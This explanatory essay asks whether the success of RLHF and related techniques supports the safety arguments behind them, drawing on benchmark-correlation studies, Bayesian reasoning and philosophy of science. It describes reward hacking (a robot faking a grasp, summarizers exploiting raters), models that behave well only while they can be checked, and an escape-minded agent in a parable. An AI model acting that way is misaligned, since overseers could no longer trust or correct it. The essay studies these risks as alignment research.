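# Whether the Success of a Training Technique Is Evidence for the Safety Argument It Came From

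## Original safety designs and the techniques that followed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People rate only a sample of the outputs, and a second model, trained to predict their ratings, rates the rest. Researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the modern version in 2017 as safety research. Five years later OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, with the same methods as for its earlier model InstructGPT, according to the company's launch announcement. By 2026 the company had more than a billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

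The researchers who developed RLHF gave reasons why it should help keep AI safe, and it is natural to count ChatGPT's success as evidence for those reasons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) came close to doing so in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wrote that their work on InstructGPT had "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Just before that, they granted that their approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Both statements can be true, but then it matters which of the original reasons the success bears on, and that depends on what those reasons were.

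In this report, an *ancestor design* is an early proposal for training AI safely. A *descendant technique* is a training method in use that took ideas, methods or its name from an ancestor design. RLHF is the best known of a small group of these techniques. The *safety argument* is the reasoning, including its premises, for why the ancestor design would keep a capable AI doing what people want.

### Reward, reward models and overseers

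In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that high-reward behavior becomes more likely. In an Atari video game, the reward can be the game's score. Most tasks that people want machines to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer can write a formula that roughly captures a well-scrambled egg, but training then pushes the robot towards whatever scores well on the formula, which may not be a well-scrambled egg. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high reward in a way its designers did not want.

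A reward model is a neural network that replaces the formula. It learns from people's judgments to produce the number, so nobody has to write the goal down. The *overseer* supplies those judgments and can be a person, another model, or a person working with a model.

An overseer can usually see that a simulated robot has fallen over, but it is harder to tell whether a large computer network is secure. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that the overseer cannot judge unaided. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the aim as empowering a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model.

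### The ancestor designs

**Learning from human preferences (2017).** The trainee was a program that played Atari games or moved a simulated robot, and it began by acting at random. Every so often the system sent a contractor two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long. The contractor picked the better clip, or called a tie, or declined to compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while the program, at the same time, learned to maximize the reward that the model predicted. If the predicted rewards over the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the assumed probability that the person prefers the first clip is

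$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

so equal totals give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives the first clip about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of someone's time, taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

The main safety argument, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), was that it is safer if people do not have to write goals, because using a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or getting the complex goal slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) added that a person who reviews behavior throughout training can spot and correct what goes wrong.

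Both announcements also described failures. One robot trained to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. When feedback stopped early in training, a program playing Pong settled into endless rallies because the reward model overestimated the reward in situations that no person had rated. The argument therefore depends on an overseer who can tell good behavior from bad and who keeps giving feedback. Three designs from 2018 address the case where the overseer can no longer tell the difference.

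**Amplification (2018).** In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed training a question-answering model on the judgment of a person who has several copies of the model as assistants. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes the assistants a little better, so the next round can handle slightly harder questions. The hope was that this would be safe because the model would never have a crude stand-in goal to exploit. The goal lies in how the person splits questions and weighs the answers, and the model would learn it while becoming competent. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. The paper states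 that they provide no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

**Debate (2018).** *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns arguing before a human judge, who may know far less than they do. Each system learns to maximize its own chance of winning. If the design is safe, it is because lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper states this as its central claim and treats it as an empirical matter. Because people's time is expensive, the paper proposes using a reward model of the 2017 kind to judge most of the debates.

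**Recursive reward modeling (2018).** *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2017 method recursively. A user trains a first agent by ordinary feedback on tasks that the user can judge. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. The paper's example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, but other agents can summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess character development, and each of those jobs is easier than writing the novel.

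The safety argument works like a proof by induction. If reward modeling produces an aligned agent when the user can judge the outcome, and aligned assistants enable the user to judge the next outcome, then every agent in the series is aligned. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. They also point out gaps in the argument. Small mistakes by one agent may lead to larger ones in the next, and the user must divide the evaluation so that it covers every aspect of the outcome, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They presented the approach as a research direction with no guarantee of success. They also classed it as a form of amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation, so the two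 designs overlap a good deal.

**Process supervision**, which came in the early 2020s, has the overseer reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. A person may be able to check individual steps even when they can't check the whole result, and a model rewarded for each step has less to gain from using a method that nobody would approve.

### The line of descent

People had trained machines on human ratings before anyone made this kind of safety argument for the practice. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) begins its history of the practice with a 2008 system called TAMER. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues saw their contribution as scaling the approach to the large neural networks of the day by reducing the human feedback needed to less than 1% of what the program did.

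*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to language. It used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model could continue a text in a given style well enough that raters preferred its output to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The summarization models were trained on 60,000 comparisons but mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these copies to summaries written by people, apparently because some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Like the grasping robot, the models exploited the way people judged them, though in a milder form and without hiding anything. The paper's conclusion presents the work as a step towards amplification, debate and recursive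 reward modeling, all of which need people and machines to communicate in natural language.

InstructGPT followed in early 2022. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the main model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT came out that November.

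Critique models, which point out flaws in another model's output, date from the same period. In 2022 OpenAI trained one to criticize summaries, and in 2024 it trained another to find bugs in code. In the debate paper, Irving and colleagues had already imagined a system that both gives answers and points out flaws in answers, as a step toward full debate.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, often a long one, before they answer, arrived in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Much of their training is outcome-based. A program checks the final answer to a math problem or runs tests on code, and the result is the reward, so no reward model is needed. Lambert traces the usual name for this, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to a 2024 project called Tülu 3, and credits the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making it popular in 2025. RLHF is still used, but much of the "human"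 feedback now comes from AI, and the industry now focuses mainly on other methods.

| Ancestor design | Descendant technique | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | RLHF for chatbots | Comparisons between outputs; a reward model; reinforcement learning against it | Fresh feedback all through training; human feedback as the only guidance; in many cases the human rater |
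| Debate (2018) | Critique models | A model that shows a judge what is wrong with an answer | The opponent who argues back; reward for winning |
| Recursive reward modeling (2018) | Critique models and other AI help for raters | A trained model that helps to evaluate another | The planned series of agents, from narrow tasks to broad ones |
| Amplification (2018) | Reasoning models | Hard problems worked through in smaller steps; training on the result | The person who picks the subquestions and combines the answers |
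| Process supervision (early 2020s) | Reasoning models | Written intermediate steps | In outcome-based training, any reward for the steps themselves |

The first row shows a documented line of descent, and many of the same people worked on both the original design and the later technique. The link in the amplification row is closer to a resemblance. Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, in which a search finds better moves and a network learns to imitate them. They wrote that the main difference is AlphaZero's external objective, winning the game, which amplification lacks. Reasoning models that learn from checked answers do have an external objective, so by that test they are closer to AlphaZero than to amplification.

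Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that debate and amplification assume a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Today's models get most of their abilities earlier, from predicting enormous amounts of text, and later training mainly brings out and refines those abilities. On Dung and Mai's reading, the reason to trust an amplified model was that everything it can do originates in human supervision. That reason doesn't apply to a model trained on much of the internet before human supervision begins.

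### Which ancestor RLHF descends from

RLHF can be traced to either the 2017 method alone or the larger plan that the method was meant to serve. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a defense of the work by one of its main developers, describes RLHF as a first step. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble because evaluating consequences is hard, and he was already interested in amplification as a remedy. But most machine learning researchers at the time thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, and none of the more complex schemes could work without it. The plan was to have RLHF running on language models in the first half of 2018 and an amplification prototype by about the end of that year, but both estimates turned out to be too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a similar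 idea, to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues also called RLHF an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. This is clearly right as a description of the engineering, since recursive reward modeling includes the whole 2017 method and debate uses its reward model. The safety arguments are less closely related. The 2017 argument depends on people being able to recognize good behavior when they see it, while the larger plan depends on their being able to do so with AI help when the behavior is too difficult to judge unaided. The InstructGPT project hardly tested that second case. Its contractors worked without AI assistants and were generally told to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make.

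## Showing that a technique works and showing that it is safe

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had "validated" alignment techniques. They could have meant that the techniques run on a large language model or that people like the results, and both are true. They could also have meant that the reasons for expecting the techniques to keep AI safe are correct, but a technique can be a great success as a product without showing that those reasons are correct.

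*Capability vindication* is evidence that people can build a design and that it makes models more useful. *Safety vindication* is evidence that the reasons given for a design's safety are sound in the conditions they were about. Each term covers more than one finding, as in the example of debate.

On the capability side, the minimum requirement is that someone can build the technique. For debate, this means that two models trained to argue do learn to argue, at a price a laboratory will pay. The technique may also improve the product, for example because answers that survive a debate are more often correct. And it may barely reduce performance elsewhere, so that the model still writes code as well as before.

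To show that a technique is safe, researchers have to show that the mechanism in its safety argument works. Irving and colleagues expected debate to be safe because they thought lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so an experiment would have to show that false answers lose because opponents expose them. Better answers alone wouldn't show this, since the models might just know more about the subject. The mechanism also has to keep working when the AI is more capable than its overseer. In debate, it would have to work even when the debaters know far more than the judge and can build arguments that no person could fully check.

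This last finding matters more for some arguments than for others. Success with an ordinary chatbot can confirm a fair part of the 2017 argument for human feedback. The 2018 designs are meant for overseers who are less capable than the AI they oversee, so a success without such an overseer leaves open whether the designs work for that purpose.

### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the performance lost by using a safer method. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* defines it more broadly, to include the extra money and time needed to make an AI aligned rather than unaligned. In the entry of the same title on LessWrong, a related forum, the tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system destroys all its performance. Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax, through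 persuasion or coordination, and doing research that lowers it.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formal version,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. If the score falls from 70 to 67, the tax is 3. If it rises to 72, the tax is −2.

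Negative values are possible. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) points out that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the raw model it was built from, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a tax. A commenter replied that this mixes two kinds of training. GPT-4 learned to answer questions, which made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and it also learned to decline dangerous requests, which probably made it slightly less useful. The total can be negative even if the safety training reduces usefulness. A fairer baseline would be a model with all of the helpfulness training and none of the safety training, but the formula above doesn't use one.

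Another commenter noted that alignment work could make today's AI more useful on average even if a safe version of a future, world-changing AI remained much harder to build than a dangerous one. The post's authors agreed. The evidence on current systems is mixed, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

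A low alignment tax matters mainly for adoption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to capabilities. But these properties also make an unsound technique easier to adopt.

### The inference and its premises

The disputed inference appears in blunt form in a 2024 post titled *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, which attributes to some optimists the view that "RLHF has shown that alignment is quite tractable" and calls it completely wrong. For any technique, the reasoning needs something like these premises:

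1. The technique descends from the ancestor design.
2. The technique succeeded.
3. It succeeded because of features that the design specified.
4. The safety argument for the design rests on those same features.
5. The success came in conditions where a flaw in the argument would have shown.

The conclusion is that the technique's success supports the safety argument. Showing that the technique works requires only premise 2. The invented cases below show that any one of the five premises can fail while the others hold, or would hold if the success were real.

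**Descent** requires that the builders took ideas or methods from the design; a shared name is not enough. Suppose a legal software firm has two copies of a model argue over contracts in front of a paralegal, because its founder used to coach moot court, and nobody there has heard of the debate proposal. Premise 1 is false in this case, but the firm's results could still bear on the argument for debate, because their value as evidence doesn't depend on who had the idea first. Descent is therefore a reason to expect shared features, and it adds very little once somebody has checked those features directly.

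Success requires a measure, a comparison and a result that holds up outside the test. Suppose a laboratory trains a coding model with the help of a critic, and the model's score on a bug-finding test rises by 20 points. If the test's answers were in the training data, and the model finds no more bugs in new code than its predecessor did, the technique has not succeeded.

**Cause** is harder to establish, because it takes a comparison that removes only the feature and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a company begins to reward each step of a math tutor's reasoning and the tutor's scores jump, but the company also doubled the model's size that month. When it trains a model of the new size without the step rewards, the scores are just as high.

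A technique's success supports the safety argument behind it only if both depend on the same features. Suppose a model summarizes long reports for an official, who also reads a random tenth of the reports in full. The safety argument depends on these random checks, since the model can't tell which summaries someone will compare with the original. A ministry adopts the whole design and is delighted because the summaries save weeks of reading, so it would be equally delighted without the checks.

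Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks something like this happened to the 2018 designs. In *What just happened?* (2026), he writes that any theoretical merits they had "were immediately decoupled" from their authors' later engineering work on RLHF. For example, the case for amplification relied on the safety of imitating people, but the language-model papers that followed added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo's complaint applies less to the 2017 argument, which was always about learning a reward from human judgments. One reply to the 2024 post makes a similar point, expressing doubt that Christiano and others ever meant RLHF to give AI the right values. So we can't assess Premise 4 without first specifying which safety argument is meant.

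The most demanding requirement is **revealing conditions**, meaning that the trial must include cases where the model would behave differently if the safety argument were wrong. Suppose accountants train a model to prepare tax returns by approving or rejecting its work, and the safety argument is that it will stay honest even on returns too complicated for them to follow. If every return in the trial is simple enough to check, a model that is honest only when the accountants could catch it would do as well as one that is always honest, so the model's success doesn't show that the safety argument is right.

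Premise 5 can also fail on easy tasks if the measure of success is too close to the training signal. RLHF trains a model to produce whatever people judge to be good, so we should expect high approval ratings whether the outputs are good or merely look good. The robot that held its hand in front of the camera had its evaluators' approval, and it would have counted as a success if that approval had been the only evidence.

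### When usefulness and safety overlap

Showing that a technique works is hard to separate from showing that it is safe when the technique trains instruction following. If someone asks an AI agent to delete the temporary files on a server and it deletes only those, its action is both useful and safe. If training makes this behavior more likely, that seems to show both that the technique works and that it is safe.

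The best case for giving up the distinction is roughly that safety means an AI does what people want, and people pay for AI that does what they want, so the record of useful work is itself a safety record. One commenter on the negative-tax post calls usefulness and alignment, in this setting, two measures of a similar thing, since an AI that ignored every instruction would be neither useful nor aligned. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, whom Scott Alexander quotes in *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026), says that alignment research "is simply capabilities research" that patches particular bugs. Decker compares it to aviation, where engineers have no grand theory of why airplanes crash. They find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and go on to the next fault, and they would treat any new kind of aircraft the same way. On this view, there is no separate safety vindication to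 look for, and arguments about AI systems that outmatch their overseers are speculation until such systems exist, at which point people will test and patch them too.

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are good terms for describing AIs but poor ones for classifying research. RLHF makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently, so there is little point in asking whether it was alignment or capabilities research. A reply in the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* adds that if "capabilities" covers anything that makes an AI more desirable to a customer, alignment research is by definition a subset of capabilities research, though a very small one.

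A single experiment can provide evidence that a technique works, that it is safe, or both, so the distinction applies to individual observations rather than to whole studies. Suppose two models both followed every instruction in a long trial. One follows instructions everywhere, while the other does whatever earns approval, which during the trial meant following instructions. A customer would find them equally useful and couldn't tell them apart. They differ only where nobody can check the work, which is the situation the 2018 safety arguments address.

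Alexander answers Decker with a story that has the same structure. Decker falls into Hell and works for demons who are stronger than he is but very slow. They beat him for mistakes and escape attempts, and after a while he makes neither. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. They aren't worried, because he hasn't caused trouble in months. The obvious weakness of the story is that Decker wanted to escape from the start, and an AI might not want to. Alexander allows that training could instill some deeper virtue. But the story still shows that good behavior under supervision is consistent with both deeper virtue and a continuing wish to escape.

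The airplane comparison also assumes that faults appear while there is time to fix them. Ngo's 2024 post contrasts average performance, which most machine learning research tries to improve, with worst-case misbehavior, which may be very rare and may happen mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. A model that did something disastrous once in ten million tasks would still do very well on nearly every commercial measure, including customer satisfaction, which is an average.

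### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks whether tests of usefulness and tests of safety rank models in much the same order, as they should if usefulness and safety were the same property.

They started with 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and the scores of 26 chat models. They put the tests on a common scale, giving a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum

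$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

and this single number captured about 71% of the variation between models. Next they took each safety benchmark, oriented it so that higher meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treated anything below 40% as low.

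| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge, standing in for people, rates the answers highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
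| Chatbot Arena | People vote for its answers over a rival's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists machine-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

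*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* found that around half of the benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability. "Safetywashing" means presenting capability gains as safety progress. The most relevant benchmarks here are MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure the human preference that RLHF trains for, and GPQA and QuALITY, which researchers have used in experiments on scalable oversight. A higher score on any of these four could come from a safer model or just a more capable one.

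The study's example from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, makes the mechanism easy to see. A common measure, the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is how often the model is right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(a-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[a(1-a)\right]$$

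Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is always 90% confident and right 95% of the time is slightly miscalibrated, but it scores 0.05, which is far better, because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure built from the first part alone had a 20.1% correlation.

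They recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report how scores correlate with capabilities and build tests that don't track capability. They also recommended that developers claim a safety gain only when safety has improved by more than capability growth would bring anyway, and that safety researchers not work on problems that scaling will fix.

Some of the paper's rhetoric goes further than the correlations support. When a benchmark has a high correlation, a higher score doesn't identify what improved, but the benchmark is still worth something because a truthful answer is good however the model produced it. Ren and colleagues call many of the distinctions between preference alignment and capabilities "distinctions without a difference". Yet they also write that if the dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. In that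 case there is a real difference that the benchmarks don't measure. The negative correlations in the table are also evidence against treating safety and capability as the same thing.

Readers of the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety training could increase together without either causing the other. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive with no change to the test. Anyone could also shift a correlation by choosing which models to include. A co-author of the study agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and don't show causation, but defended them as a practical starting point.

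Later work took the same general approach and found less clear results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly with each other, and some tracked capability tests more closely. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, correlated more with reasoning than with other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Whether two benchmarks used the same AI judge predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same subject. Desai and colleagues caution that the weak agreement may reflect how varied "safety" is, and that they didn't separate out general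 ability.

Tests of models acting as agents give more direct evidence that a model can be more useful without being safer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, scored models from 2024 and 2025 on general knowledge and compared the ranking with two kinds of behavior. General knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks across 20 models, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the comparison to 40 models, so it may not stay negative as more are added. An earlier apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, had already disappeared when they compared 18.

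Developers seem to be able to change safety separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. They don't call this causal, because each developer contributed only a few models and a knowledge test may miss skills that agents need. Still, a difference in safety between models with the same score must come from something the test doesn't measure.

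## How much a success should change belief in a safety argument

A success that fails some of the five premises can still count for something. How much it counts depends on two probabilities: how likely the success was if the safety argument is sound, and how likely it was if the argument is unsound. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*,

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

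where $E$ is the evidence and $H$ is the claim. To update a belief, turn its probability into odds, multiply by the ratio and turn the result back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was. This is Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses to explain how evidence supports hypotheses.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A laboratory proposes to train an AI programmer together with a second AI that cross-examines it about its code, while a human engineer decides which to believe. The feasibility claim, F, is that the laboratory can train such a pair at a reasonable cost and get better software. The safety claim, S, is that cross-examination would keep the AI programmer honest even about code that no person can understand. S could be true even if nobody ever manages to build the design. The staff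 give each claim a 30% chance and treat the two as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change their estimate of the other.

The staff build a prototype, and the software gets better. They think this had a probability of 0.80 if F is true and 0.05 if F is false, since a lucky run or a leaked test could produce the same result. The likelihood ratio is 16, so odds of 3 to 7 become 48 to 7, and the probability of F rises from 30% to about 87%. The probability of S stays at exactly 30%, because the staff assume that the prototype's results depend only on F.

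Then the product goes on sale and does very well. Programmers judge it by code they can run and read, whereas S is about code that nobody can follow, so the product would probably have sold even if S were false. Suppose that, once the prototype works, the chance of good sales is 0.90 if S is true and 0.85 if it is false. The chance is slightly lower if S is false because a dishonest programmer might embarrass the company in public. The ratio is about 1.06, so the probability of S rises from 30% to about 31%.

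The laboratory could instead test S directly by rewarding the programmer for hiding a flaw in code too complicated for the engineer, and counting how often the cross-examination exposes the flaw. If a good result has a probability of 0.6 when S is true and 0.2 when it is false, the ratio is 3, and a good result raises the probability of S from 30% to about 56%. Even if S is true, this test is less likely to go well than the launch was, but a good result is much stronger evidence.

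About 19 successful launches, each with a ratio of 1.06, would provide as much evidence as one passed test if the launches were independent. They probably aren't. If the first product sold well because customers couldn't see the flaw, the next 18 would sell well for the same reason.

Most of the disagreement is about the 0.85. Nicholas Decker, who compared alignment research to aviation, might expect an unsound design to show its faults quickly and lose customers. Someone who lowered the 0.85 to 0.45 for that reason would get a likelihood ratio of 2, and the same sales would raise the probability of S to about 46%. Sales figures can't settle which number is right, because it depends on how well the product would have sold if S were false.

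How much a success should change belief also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* gives an example in which only 1 theory in 50 is true, every true theory succeeds and 5% of false ones do. A true theory is then 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one, but a successful theory still has only about a 30% chance of being true. If F had started at 2% instead of 30%, the prototype would have raised it to about 25%.

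### When half of a plan is untested

People who fund the laboratory will probably ask about the whole plan, "F and S", which is a practical design that keeps an AI honest. Its probability starts at 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, and rises to 0.87 × 0.30, or about 26%, after the prototype. This nearly threefold increase comes entirely from F. More prototypes could bring F close to certainty, but the plan can't rise above 30% while S stays at 30%.

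Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking problem, because it arises with any claim tacked on. If S were the claim that a distant moon has a hidden ocean, and it also started at 30%, the prototype would still raise the probability of "F and S" from 9% to 26%.

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, count S as an irrelevant addition to F when, given F, adding S makes the evidence no more or less likely. They prove that evidence for F still raises the probability of the conjunction in such cases, but by a smaller amount:

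$$P(F \wedge S \mid E) - P(F \wedge S) = P(S \mid F)\,\big[P(F \mid E) - P(F)\big]$$

In the example, F gains 57 percentage points and the plan gains 30% of that, about 17 points. The likelihood ratio is also lower for the plan, about 3.6 compared with 16 for F. But the result depends on how one measures support. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives 2.9 for both F and the plan, so by that measure the added claim doesn't reduce the support.

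Deborah Mayo, in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), agrees with Clark Glymour that this answer scarcely solves the real problem. Patrick Maher objects in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* that showing a smaller boost only softens the conflict with intuition. The smaller boost does little to protect a laboratory's funders, because 26% still looks like good news about safety. The mistake is to infer "this is evidence for S" from "this is evidence for F and S". Hawthorne and Fitelson's approach rejects that inference, as it must, because otherwise a software prototype would be evidence of an ocean on a distant moon.

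**If F and S are not independent**, the prototype can be evidence about S. Hawthorne and Fitelson give the example of a coin. If the coin is fair, the first toss is no evidence about the second, but the chance of heads on the second still depends on whether the coin is fair. Similarly, S might make no difference to the prototype's results once we know whether F is true, and still be more likely if F is true.

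Suppose S has a 44% chance if F is true and a 24% chance if it is false, so its overall chance is still 30%. The prototype then raises the chance of S to about 41%. Such a link could exist because the 2017 method of learning from human preferences needs people who can recognize good behavior, both to train anything useful and to keep it safe. Evidence that people can do this would make both more likely.

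Feasibility could also be evidence against safety. For example, quick judgments from hurried raters might make a method affordable but also easy to exploit. If S has a 16% chance when F is true and a 36% chance when F is false, the same prototype lowers the probability of S to about 19%. So anyone who cites feasibility as evidence of safety needs a separate argument about how the two are connected. Even with the favorable numbers, evidence that bears on S only through F can't raise the probability of S above 44%.

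### Which parts of a theory a success supports

The example had only two claims, already separated, but a real safety argument has many premises, and someone has to work out which of them a success depended on. Philosophers of science have long faced a version of this problem in the debate over scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. The best-known argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if those theories were not at least approximately true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* traces this argument to Hilary Putnam.

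Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of once-successful theories that we now think were wrong about what exists. It includes the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory that heat is a fluid, and the theory that light travels through a material called the ether. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory led to the surprising prediction that a round disc's shadow would have a bright spot at its center, and experiment confirmed it. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose central terms don't.

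That guess is hard to check, and even an accurate count wouldn't show that success is a poor sign of truth. Peter Lewis pointed out that if false theories vastly outnumber true ones, most successful theories may be false even though very few false theories succeed. But Laudan's examples show that a theory can make impressive predictions while being wrong about something central to it.

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos responded in the 1990s that a success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it, a view now known as *selective confirmation*. Kitcher distinguished the claims used in a theory's explanations from those that only seem to be required in the background. Psillos asked whether a prediction still follows when a claim is left out or replaced by another reasonable one. He argued that the successes of the caloric theory didn't depend on the assumption that heat is a material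 substance, and so didn't support it.

A success sometimes gives no support to a claim that was used to achieve it. Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, imagines a doctor who wrongly decides that a patient has the adenovirus and then correctly predicts how the symptoms will develop. The false belief implies that the patient has one of the cold viruses, which is true and was enough for the prediction. Vickers applies this to Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Bohr correctly predicted the spectral lines of ionized helium by assuming that electrons travel along particular orbits. The orbits don't exist, but the calculation needed only the weaker claim that electrons have particular energies.

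Safety arguments contain claims like Bohr's. Suppose an argument assumes that people with AI help can judge an AI's work however difficult it is. Then they can also judge an ordinary email or a short program, and a chatbot's success may require only that. In that case, the success supports the claim about easy work but gives little support to the claim about difficult work, which is the one that matters for a very capable AI.

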